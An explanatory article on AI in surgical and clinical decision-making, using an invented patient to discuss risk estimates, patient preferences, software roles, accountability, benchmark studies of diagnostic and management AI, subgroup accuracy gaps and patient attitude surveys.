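# Trust, judgement under uncertainty and accountability in AI-assisted surgery and other clinical decisions

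## What does a surgical decision need besides a correct diagnosis?

AI-assisted surgery is surgical care in which software helps with work that clinicians used to do alone. Developers usually build this software by training machine learning models on earlier patients' records or images. It can read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying after an operation, propose a treatment, label anatomy on a screen during surgery, and warn of complications afterwards. Other specialties use similar tools. Many of these tools are clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice but leaves the decision to them.

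A correct diagnosis once settled most of what a doctor had to decide, because few treatments existed. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) argues that, with more treatments available, two patients with the same disease may now need different care, depending on how each values the risks and benefits. Researchers who study how doctors think similarly distinguish diagnostic reasoning from management reasoning. *Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019) describes diagnosis as classification, in which a doctor attaches a label to a pattern of symptoms and test results. It describes management as negotiating a plan with the patient, then monitoring and adjusting it. Several plans may be reasonable for the same patient, even though a diagnosis is usually either right or wrong.

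### One patient, from diagnosis to aftermath

Ellen, an invented patient, is 76, gets breathless on the stairs and has fainted once. An ultrasound scan shows that her aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart, has narrowed severely. The diagnosis has a correct answer, and a second scan would probably settle any doubt. Ellen's hopes and the length of the hospital's waiting list have no bearing on it. Cook and colleagues argue that preferences and practical constraints should not influence any diagnosis, whereas management nearly always involves setting priorities among them.

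Her surgeon then estimates, perhaps with a calculator, that replacing the valve carries a 10% chance of death within a month. Whether Ellen lives or dies won't show whether 10% was right. The estimate can be tested only in a large group of patients given the same figure, about one in ten of whom should die (statisticians call this agreement calibration). Even a figure that passes the test may fit Ellen badly. If the data behind the calculator didn't include frailty, it can give a frail woman and a vigorous one of the same age the same risk. Evidence can help show which estimates are better, but nobody can look up the true risk for one person.

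The next decision is whether to operate or wait. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by surgeons and other hospital physicians, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) say this decision has to combine the estimated risk with anatomy, technical feasibility, timing, competing treatments, what the hospital can do, prognosis and the patient's goals. In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) use a definition of management reasoning that also includes allocating limited resources. If the hospital has one intensive-care bed tonight, that may properly affect when Ellen has her operation, but it has no effect on whether her valve is narrow.

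Some answers at this step are simply wrong. Antibiotics will not open the valve. Once the team has discarded the wrong answers, though, more than one may remain, and then the decision is preference-sensitive: the best choice depends on what the patient values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project, in *Preference-sensitive care*, uses the term for treatments with significant trade-offs in the quality or length of life. Its authors contrast a broken hip, for which they list surgical repair and no alternative, with gallstones that cause occasional pain. A patient with gallstones can wait, at the risk of a serious attack and urgent surgery later, or can have the gallbladder out now, which works very well but carries a small risk of serious complications. Ellen's choice resembles the gallstones. (Even the hip is less clear-cut than the contrast implies, since a person in the last days of life might reasonably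 decline the repair.)

Ellen consents when she authorises one of the options, and her signature is the smaller part of consent. Mulley and colleagues hold that a doctor who recommends a treatment needs a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. They describe three conversations that lead to one. In the "team talk", the surgeon tells Ellen that she has a real choice and that it depends on what matters to her. In the "option talk", he explains the risks and benefits of both courses, including the one without surgery, and watches how she reacts. He begins the "decision talk" by asking whether she feels ready to decide or would like a recommendation, which he should give if she asks for it.

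They illustrate what happens otherwise with two made-up patients. Linda has a breast operation because of a biopsy mix-up, and turns out never to have had cancer. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer and accepts a mastectomy, then learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead and bitterly regrets the surgery. Linda's hospital opens an inquiry at once, but nobody notices that anything went wrong with Susan.

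The word "misdiagnosis" only partly fits Susan's case, because a preference does not always exist beforehand for the surgeon to find, as a tumour does. People facing a first serious operation often have no settled view until they have talked it over, and Mulley and colleagues themselves treat a stated preference as an opinion based on what the patient knows at that moment. Ellen's answer cannot be false in the way that a scan report or the surgeon's account of the valve can, but it can be hasty or at odds with what she has said she cares about. In that case, the surgeon should point out the mismatch and keep talking.

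Suppose she agrees to surgery. With her heart stopped, the surgeon finds that the ring of tissue that must hold the new valve is narrower than the scan suggested. He can quickly sew in a small valve, or he can widen the ring, which makes the operation longer and riskier but lets blood flow more freely for years afterwards. He can measure the ring, but the measurement alone doesn't determine which risk to take. That depends on her values, and she is unconscious, so he has to decide within minutes, based on what he learned about her beforehand.

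Ellen dies nine days later, and her daughter asks what happened. Part of the answer is factual, such as whether the scan was right or whether someone gave the wrong dose of a drug. But her death does not show that the operation was a mistake. If the estimate was sound, about one in ten such patients die even when the team does everything well. *Management Reasoning*, an essay on the Johns Hopkins site CLOSLER, makes the general point that an outcome, good or bad, need not reflect the quality of the decision. A fair judgement of the surgeon depends on what he knew, what he told Ellen, which options he offered and why he chose as he did in the operating room.

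### The same probabilities, a different right choice

Go back to the moment before Ellen decides, and put numbers on it. The operation carries a 10% risk of death within a month and otherwise gives her five years of life. Waiting gives her two and a half years for certain. (No real prognosis is so tidy.) If the weeks lived by those who die early count as nothing, expected survival is

operation: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years
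waiting: 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 years

On that measure, the operation is much better. But Ellen's first grandchild is due in a little over five weeks, and she wants most of all to be alive in six weeks. Her chance of that is 90% with the operation and 100% without it, so she has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on any mistake about the probabilities.

Whether Ellen should wait depends on how much she wants to be there for the birth. Let *w* be the number of additional years of life that she would value as much as being there. Waiting is then worth 2.5 + *w*. The operation is worth 0.9 × (5 + *w*), or 4.5 + 0.9*w*, because she gets both the years and the birth only if she survives. Waiting is better when 0.1*w* is more than 2, so when *w* is more than 20. If the birth is worth five years to her, she should still have the operation, by 9 to 7.5. If it is worth twenty-five years, she should wait.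 Most people with Ellen's prognosis would probably not value the birth at more than twenty years, but someone who literally wants it "above everything else" would. The surgeon cannot learn from data about heart valves whether Ellen does.

A good surgeon would also ask whether the operation could wait for two months. If it could, at the same risk, Ellen might have both the birth and most of the extra years, and the dilemma would mostly disappear. The example works only if she must have the operation now or not at all. In real cases, much of the skill lies in finding an option that nobody had considered.

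McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) analysed a real choice of this kind in lung cancer, where surgery may offer a longer life than radiotherapy but carries the immediate risk of opening the chest. They concluded that doctors should choose therapies based on patients' attitudes as well as objective measures of survival.

A computer could do all of this arithmetic, and the arithmetic doesn't require a human to ask Ellen about the birth. But someone or something has to find out *w*, or a rougher equivalent, before anyone calls one of the options best.

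### Software that informs, recommends or acts

Software can play three roles in Ellen's case. It informs when it only displays the 10% estimate. It recommends when it displays advice for or against the operation. It acts when it does something to her without anyone approving it first, such as adjusting the flow of a blood-pressure drug while she is under anaesthetic.

Official schemes also classify medical software by its role in care, but they define the categories differently. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, separated software that informs clinical management from software that drives it and from software that treats or diagnoses, in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It also graded each use by the seriousness of the patient's condition, so the same role ranks higher in a stroke than in a migraine. The American Medical Association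 (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to describe their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes. Assistive software presents relevant data without interpreting them, and augmentative software adds a derived measure such as a risk score. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I the program recommends and a clinician accepts or rejects, so the class includes software that cannot act without a clinician's agreement. At Level II the program goes ahead unless a clinician stops it in time, and at Level III it starts the treatment itself and continues until a clinician intervenes.

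That label seems less strange when we consider how much the doctor's agreement adds. Leivaditis and colleagues distinguish decision support from decision influence, which is how much an output actually affects what is done, whatever the software's formal role. An advisory program can end up determining what is done in two ways.

One is routine deference. Imagine that the surgeons at Ellen's hospital follow the program's recommendation in 99 cases out of 100. That figure alone is weak evidence of deference, because good surgeons would often agree with good advice anyway. But if they would also have followed the opposite recommendation, the program's output determined the decision and the surgeons only approved it. Even diligent doctors can defer in this way if they are short of time or if the hospital makes it awkward to depart from the recommendation. Leivaditis and colleagues would have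 clinicians record their reasons whenever a decision departs materially from the recommendation. The record would help anyone who later had to explain the case, but if only disagreement requires a written justification, agreement becomes easier.

The other way is eligibility. Suppose the hospital sends patients to the surgical team only if their predicted risk of death is below 8%. Ellen, at 10%, never meets the surgeon. Nobody overrules her or makes a recommendation, but the operation is never among her options, and no one asks about the grandchild. Leivaditis and colleagues call such a score an implicit veto, because "high risk" has become "not a candidate" without anyone justifying that step. A mistaken veto is also hard to discover, because no one can observe whether a patient who never had the operation would have survived it.

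Formal definitions can miss both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the maker must intend the software to support the clinician's judgement, not to "replace or direct" it, and must intend clinicians to review the basis of the advice so that they do not rely primarily on it. Actual use on a busy ward may differ from what the maker intended. Leivaditis and colleagues propose that hospitals govern a system by its actual influence, with stricter demands as that influence grows and as the consequences become harder to reverse. Nobody has yet tried this in practice, and measuring actual influence is harder than checking the maker's stated intent. The proposal would, however, correctly class the 8% rule as a system that decides.

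It is not wrong in itself for a model to influence a surgeon. If the model predicts deaths better than surgeons do, a surgeon who ignores it out of habit puts Ellen at risk. Leivaditis and colleagues make the same point.

### Trust, reliance, and who answers for the result

Discussions of medical AI use several words as if they were interchangeable, and Ellen's case pulls them apart.

Reliance is acting on a system's output. The surgeon relies on the calculator when he tells Ellen "one in ten". He can rely on it even if he privately doubts it, either because it has worked well enough before or because he has nothing better.

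Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something when one could be harmed. Ellen trusts the surgeon when she lets him stop her heart, knowing that she may die and that she cannot check his work while he does it. People who trust another person also expect goodwill. Ellen counts on the surgeon to consider her interests and to tell her if a colleague across town does this operation better. He would betray her if he recommended the operation to fill his list, whereas an error by the calculator would only be bad luck with a tool. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, trace this kind of trust to the patient's vulnerability and to the need to make serious decisions under uncertainty. They argue that when software is involved, Ellen must also trust the surgeon to use the program's output responsibly, and he needs grounds for trusting the program. Philosophers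 disagree over whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense that includes goodwill.

Responsibility means having a duty over a decision and deserving praise or blame for how one carries it out. It can be divided, as in the scheme of Leivaditis and colleagues, where the surgeon must judge whether the 10% figure applies to Ellen, the developer must have validated the calculator, and the hospital must check that it works on local patients and track which version is running. Ellen keeps the authority to set her own goals and to accept or refuse surgery.

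Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to the people it affects and to bear consequences for it. The surgeon owes Ellen's daughter an explanation even if he did nothing wrong, and he may also have to explain his decision to a hospital review that could restrict his practice.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the practitioner fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty would do in similar circumstances, and whether that failure caused the harm. If Ellen understood the risk and the surgeon operated competently, he is accountable for her death but probably not liable for it. If a faulty update had made the calculator show 10% when her risk was 30%, the developer would be responsible for the defect, but the surgeon would still have to answer to her daughter.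 A court might then have to decide whether the developer, the surgeon or the hospital should pay.

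## How good is AI at clinical decisions?

In diagnosis, the part of Ellen's case that has a correct answer, AI systems now outscore most doctors who take the same tests. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of the MAI-DxO system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%.

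### Diagnosis in a simulation

The 304 hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned each one into a simulation, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a single final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If they order a test that the patient's own doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and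 found none that gave the diagnosis away.

MAI-DxO has a language model play the roles of five doctors who debate each step. For example, one ranks the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. MAI-DxO works with models from several companies.

The physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references but only 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). They also worked alone. A generalist who met one of these patients in a hospital would call a specialist, so 36% probably understates what a hospital can do. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, so the gap there, 80% against 47%, is more informative.

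The simulated patient never refuses a biopsy or asks to go home. Nori and colleagues counted each test's dollar price, partly as a stand-in for how invasive it was. Nobody received treatment, so the scores can't show whether anyone would have lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them separately. EconoTimes found no start date for the study.

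*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared an older model, OpenAI's o1, with two senior physicians on 76 emergency-room cases, using real patients' records from that hospital. From the notes made at first triage, when little information was available, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from o1.

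That is a strong result about second opinions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release that called it a result about emergency-room decisions, since the task involved neither real-time decisions nor managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues largely concede this. They write that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that the exact diagnosis may matter less.

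AI has done less well in other tests of diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which leading models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider first. A model that omits a dangerous possibility early on may never suggest the test that would reveal it.

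### Choosing a treatment

Management reasoning is harder to grade, because several plans may be reasonable. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, five written cases and asked it what to do next. Its median score was 89%, and physicians using their usual resources scored 34%. The physicians' answers came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

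*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a Substack post by allenlimd, argues that the scoring rewards long lists. According to the post, graders awarded points across 22 items and deducted none for wrong or unnecessary tests. A doctor who orders only the two tests that matter would then score lower than an AI that orders everything. This is a serious flaw, because unnecessary tests can lead to unnecessary operations. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also produce long lists and scored only 42% under the same rules.

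In a larger study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), Google's research system AMIE and 21 primary care physicians used text chat to treat actors playing patients, in 100 scenarios with three visits each. Specialists who did not know which plans were AMIE's judged 95% of its first-visit plans appropriate, against 72% of the physicians'. By the third visit the figures were 98% and 81%. AMIE was also much more precise about treatments, naming the drug, the dose and how long to take it. Some of that advantage may come from the format, since a doctor typing in a chat window might leave such details for the prescription.

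The scenarios followed British clinical guidelines, and both sides could consult a library of them. This gave the specialists a fair standard for judging the plans, but it also favoured decisions that guidelines already cover. Such a test can miss what matters in a case like Ellen's, where a specialist could fairly call either surgery or waiting appropriate without knowing about the grandchild.

Neither study settles how well AI would do in surgery. Brodeur and colleagues name surgical decisions among those that their cases do not represent.

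### Ranking surgical patients by risk

Surgeons have more experience with software that predicts death or complications. Researchers usually grade it on discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The common measure is the AUC, or C-statistic. For a model that predicts death, this is the probability that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

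Leivaditis and colleagues describe three comparisons between machine learning and older methods. In one, Benedetto and colleagues pooled 15 studies of death after heart surgery. The best machine-learning models from each study had a combined C-statistic of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. This means that if 100 patients who died were each paired with one who survived, machine learning would assign the higher risk to the patient who died in about 88 pairs, and logistic regression in about 81. Using only the best model from each study somewhat overstates machine learning's advantage, because part of the best model's lead is usually due to luck.

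Sinha and colleagues found a much smaller gain in a single large dataset of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom, of whom 6,258 died in hospital. The machine-learning models reached an AUC of about 0.834, compared with about 0.818 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk calculator. In every hundred pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the models would correctly rank the patient who died as higher risk in fewer than two more pairs than EuroSCORE II.

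Fuchs and colleagues reviewed 13 studies published between 2020 and 2026 and found that machine learning performed as well as conventional scores or better. Its reported lead in AUC ranged from 0.006 to 0.42. Since no AUC can exceed 1, a lead of 0.42 means that the conventional score had an AUC of at most 0.58, barely better than guessing. Either that score was very weak or the reported lead is wrong. Fuchs and colleagues also found that few studies had tested their models at other hospitals or on later patients, and they raised the possibility of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that would not be available at the time of prediction.

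### Why a better ranking may leave decisions alone

Suppose that a new model does rank patients better. The AUC considers only their order. If a faulty model doubled every patient's risk from 10% to 20%, or from 2% to 4%, its AUC would not change, although Ellen would face a very different choice. (Whether the percentages themselves are right is the matter of calibration.)

Much of the improvement in ranking may also be among patients whose treatment wouldn't change. Fewer than 3% of the patients in Sinha's study died. If a model correctly raises one patient's estimated risk from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 2% to 1%, it has ranked them better, but both will still have the operation.

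A new estimate matters when it carries a patient past the point where the best choice changes, and that point depends on the patient. Take Ellen's choice again: five years if she survives surgery, two and a half if she waits, and a birth worth *w* more. If *p* is the risk of dying from surgery, she should have the operation when

(1 − *p*) × (5 + *w*) > 2.5 + *w*

which is the same as *p* < 2.5 / (5 + *w*).

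If the birth adds nothing, surgery is better at any risk below 50%. If the birth is worth five years, that threshold falls to 25%, and if it is worth twenty, to 10%. Suppose a better model raises her estimated risk from 10% to 14%. She should still have surgery in the first two cases. In the third, the options were equally good at 10%, so the new estimate favours waiting. Whether the change affects her decision depends on how much the birth is worth to her, which the AUC does not take into account.

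Statisticians have a measure that comes closer. Net benefit takes a chosen risk threshold, *t*, above which doctors would act differently, and calculates

net benefit = (correct alarms ÷ all patients) − (false alarms ÷ all patients) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

As the threshold rises, each false alarm counts more against the model. Leivaditis and colleagues report that Sinha's machine-learning models had more net benefit than EuroSCORE II, so the improvement was not limited to pairs of patients whose ranking doesn't matter. Sinha and colleagues still judged its clinical impact modest. Net benefit also assumes that doctors act on the model's estimate. The estimate won't change Ellen's treatment if a surgeon who has examined her has already guessed that she is frail, or if the hospital has no other treatment to offer.

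### Better plans, similar outcomes

Software can also help plan the operation itself. Early lung cancer may need a lobectomy, which removes one of the lungs' five lobes, or a segmentectomy, which removes only part of a lobe. For a segmentectomy, the surgeon has to know exactly where the patient's vessels and airways run, which varies from person to person.

Leivaditis and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues tested software that builds a three-dimensional model of the lung from scans. Ten thoracic surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without it. With the software, they made 41% fewer errors about unusual anatomy, and planning took 25% less time. They also made 35% fewer errors in choosing the procedure, and their accuracy in choosing it rose by 8%, which implies that they chose wrongly in roughly one case in five without the software and one in seven with it.

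Geng and colleagues looked back at 1,197 patients who had one of the two operations, and matched patients with similar characteristics to make the groups easier to compare. Surgeons who had planned a segmentectomy with the 3D model carried out the planned procedure 97.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for those who had only ordinary flat scans. Outcomes during and after surgery were otherwise largely the same.

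A better plan may not lead to a better outcome, partly because surgeons can correct a plan during the operation. A surgeon who opens the chest and finds an unexpected artery can change course, and the patient may still end up with the right operation. The 80% figure includes such changes as failures of planning, but they aren't necessarily failures of care. Sometimes the two plans were almost equally good to begin with. Blood loss also depends on the surgeon's skill and the patient's general health, which better images don't change.

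Another reason is that a real benefit can be too small for a study to detect. If the software corrects the plan for 8 patients in 100, and a wrong plan raises the risk of a complication from 10% to 20%, the risk for those eight patients halves. But complications across all hundred fall by only 0.8 of a percentage point, say from 10.8% to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 20,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Geng's study had 1,197 altogether, so its result is compatible with no benefit and also with a worthwhile one. And because it counted problems around the time of surgery, it could not settle whether the software affects whether cancer returns years later.

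Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that the 3D models look useful but that broader claims about patient outcomes are premature. That seems right, though cutting planning time by a quarter has some value even if patients do no better. Evidence about outcomes is also thin in cardiac surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey of that field by Sulague and colleagues, which found 81 AI studies up to February 2024. Only 20 examined patient outcomes, while 35 focused on model performance.

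### Language models on difficult heart operations

Language models can discuss a whole case, including which operation to do, so they come closer to surgical judgement than a risk score does. Leon and colleagues wrote 15 complex cardiac-surgery scenarios and had surgeons rate five models' answers on ten aspects of quality. According to a summary by Leivaditis and colleagues, the models' median scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.896 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's o1 scored highest.

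The averages combine very different scores. The models scored 0.920 for understanding the scenario, but only 0.549 for avoiding made-up information and 0.507 for patient safety. This suggests that an answer can show a firm grasp of the case and still propose something that would endanger the patient. A surgeon may believe such advice because the answer summarises the case accurately.

The surgeons' own ratings suggest that they sometimes accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. After rating the answers, they saw reference answers written by experts and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted approval they had first withheld in only 2.59%. On the five aspects that counted most, they withdrew it in 10.16%. Leon and colleagues concluded that accepting such reasoning was the main weakness of the partnership.

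Some of the withdrawn approvals may reflect deference to the experts. Cardiac surgery often allows several reasonable choices, and a surgeon who has just seen an "expert" answer may mark down any that differ from it. Still, the surgeons knew they were judging AI and had no patient waiting, which should have made errors easier to catch. In a clinic, they would not get an expert answer to check against afterwards. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the safety score of 0.507 is a poor guide to current systems. It is harder to dismiss the pattern of surgeons approving answers and later changing their minds, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may also make them more convincingly.

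### When accuracy differs between groups

Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy for some groups. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested software that outlines the heart on magnetic resonance scans. The study included 5,903 volunteers, 81% of them White. The software's outlines overlapped with the correct ones by about 94% for White volunteers and by 86% to 89% for volunteers from minority ethnic groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other likely causes.

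Straw and colleagues found a similar problem for women. Of the 60 papers on machine learning in heart disease they reviewed in full, only three highlighted differences in performance between the sexes. When the team rebuilt published models, overall accuracy was around 85%, but the models missed disease significantly more often in women than in men in 13 of 16 experiments on one dataset. A woman whose disease the software misses may never reach a surgeon. Deleting sex or race from the data does not reliably solve this, because other variables, such as who referred the patient, can carry much of the same information.

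The harm an error does depends on what clinicians do in response. Kalisnik and colleagues built a model that warns of kidney injury soon after heart surgery, with an AUC of 0.88, the same as Benedetto's pooled result. It caught 78.0% of patients who developed the injury and correctly cleared 78.9% of the others. About 23% of patients had the injury, so among 1,000 heart surgery patients the model would raise about 176 correct alarms and 163 false ones. That many false alarms is tolerable if an alarm leads to another blood test, but would be much harder to defend if each alarm meant a patient was denied an operation.

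Leivaditis and colleagues use the term "allocation amplification" for cases where a score controls access to treatment and a small difference in accuracy causes a large difference in who gets it. If the score at Ellen's hospital were right for men but added two percentage points to every woman's risk, the 8% cut-off would rule out surgery for every woman whose true risk is between 6% and 8%, while men with the same risk could still have it. If 150 of every 1,000 women were in that range, the two-point error would rule out surgery for 15% of women.

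The usual check would not find this error. Adding two points to every woman's risk leaves the women in the same order, so the AUC among women stays the same and could still equal the AUC among men. To find the error, the hospital would have to compare predicted with actual deaths in each group.

The stakes are even higher in transplantation because there are too few organs. In a review by Sargiotis and colleagues of 15 studies that predicted results after heart or lung transplants, AUCs ranged from 0.620 to 0.921. The patients were mainly white North Americans, and none of the studies included children. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that no score should automatically exclude patients if nobody knows how well it works for their group. They add that accurately predicting which of two patients is more likely to survive does not establish who should get the heart. Someone still has to decide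 how much weight to give the chance of survival compared with, for example, how soon each patient will die without a transplant.

Access could still be unfair without the score, because surgeons also misjudge risk, perhaps more for some groups than for others. They seldom record their estimates in a form others can check. A hospital can at least test a score on its past patients, group by group, before using it to turn anyone away.

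## What do patients and clinicians ask for before they accept AI in serious decisions?

Patients may object to a risk score, and surgeons may ignore it, even after a hospital has tested it on every group of patients. Researchers have used polls, choice experiments and interviews to ask patients and surgeons what would make AI acceptable. Most patients want a clinician to make the final decision, but it is less clear how much accuracy they would give up for that. Few of the answers come from people who were facing a serious decision at the time.

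### Why the polls seem to disagree

In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2026, 60% of US adults said they would feel uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). Two weeks later, Gallup reported that over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

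At least one adult in ten probably holds both views, since 60% and "over half" add up to more than 110%. The views are compatible because "relied on AI" suggests a doctor who has stopped checking, while Gallup's wording describes a doctor who can still overrule the software. Other wordings give different results. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

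*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026), a HealthDay report of 13 November, almost certainly describes the same Gallup poll. Its headline is misleading if it rests on the comparison that others reported. According to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), 36% of primary care clinicians believed that their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure. That gap shows that clinicians underestimate their patients' comfort with AI, but it does not show how comfortable clinicians are themselves.

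Doctors who wrongly expect patients to object to AI may do some harm, because they have a reason not to mention it. At least eight in ten American adults told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that a provider should tell them when AI helps to read scans or make a diagnosis. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) also reports that 53% think they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and that 63% would like more say. Some of the distrust concerns hospitals more than algorithms. Medical Economics (2025) reports a study in which 65.8% of US adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

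The polls also disagree on whether acceptance is rising. HealthDay (2026) reports that 42% of 1,007 people polled for Ohio State University's medical centre in January 2026 were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief informatics officer, thinks early enthusiasm is wearing off, as it does with most new technology. But Pew's 60% has not changed since its 2023 report on 11,004 adults, which IT-Online summarised, and Vaidya describes Gallup's respondents as growing more comfortable. The three organisations asked about different things, so people may be becoming less open to "AI in healthcare" in general while their view of an AI with a doctor in charge stays the same or improves.

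### How much a clinician's presence counts

Another weakness of polls is that people can ask for accuracy, a doctor, an explanation and government approval all at once. A choice experiment, or conjoint, makes them give something up. Researchers describe two options that differ in several features and ask which one the person would take. A computer sets each feature at random, so across thousands of choices, options with a doctor are on average about as accurate, and as likely to have official approval, as options without one. If people still choose the options with a doctor more often, the doctor must be the reason.

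Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues ran such an experiment with 3,000 US adults around the end of 2024 (*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Everyone compared six pairs of visits, all at the same cost, which produced 36,000 observations. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people chose it.

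| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
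| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 |

The 18.4-point difference for a clinician means that people chose about 59% of the visits with one and 41% of the visits without. In about half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so this feature could not affect the choice. When only one visit had a clinician, the figures imply that people chose it about 68% of the time. The University of Michigan's press release for the study, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, makes having a doctor sound like a requirement, but for many respondents it was a strong preference that other features of the visit could outweigh.

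For the AI systems that hospitals are likely to consider, a clinician may matter more than further accuracy. In Bracic and colleagues' study, an AI that already matches a general practitioner gains only 13.4 points by becoming better than a specialist (32.5 − 19.1), which is less than the 18.4 points for a clinician. They conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, which is true across the whole range they tested, but that range includes an AI worse than a general practitioner, which a hospital shouldn't buy.

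The experiment can't show whether people stop wanting a clinician once the AI is better than any specialist, because each figure is an average over all the other features. "Clinician present" is also vague. The researchers meant it to stand for oversight, but some respondents may just have wanted someone to talk to. People were no less willing to choose an AI whose training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people than an AI whose data nobody described. They may have assumed the worst when they were told nothing, or many of them may not have minded the imbalance.

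*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked to choose between an AI with high accuracy and reasoning they could follow and an AI with higher accuracy and reasoning they could not follow, 70.2% chose the first and 29.8% chose the second. However, the question gave no accuracy figures. Someone who pictures a difference of one percentage point can sensibly prefer the explanation, but someone who pictures a difference of twenty points probably shouldn't.

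### From a rash to cancer

The rash in the study by Bracic and colleagues is a poor proxy for Ellen's heart valve. They chose a condition of moderate risk to keep the task simple, and they expect patients' priorities to vary with the danger. Answers from the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues suggest that they do. Only 34.0% would accept AI for severe conditions such as cancer. Another 26.7% would accept it for moderately severe conditions such as appendicitis but nothing worse, 27.9% only for minor illnesses such as a cold, and 11.4% not at all.

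If AI and physicians were equally accurate, 72.9% of the same patients would want them to work together on a diagnosis, with the physician making the final decision, while 4.4% would leave the diagnosis to AI alone. These figures are not very reliable because the survey included whoever picked up a questionnaire in a participating department, usually radiology, and 72% of the patients said they knew little or nothing about AI.

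Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewed 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 whose doctors had used an AI tool to help diagnose prostate cancer from scans. The men believed that AI already read the scans more accurately than radiologists, or soon would, but they still wanted a doctor to make the final decision, however accurate the AI was.

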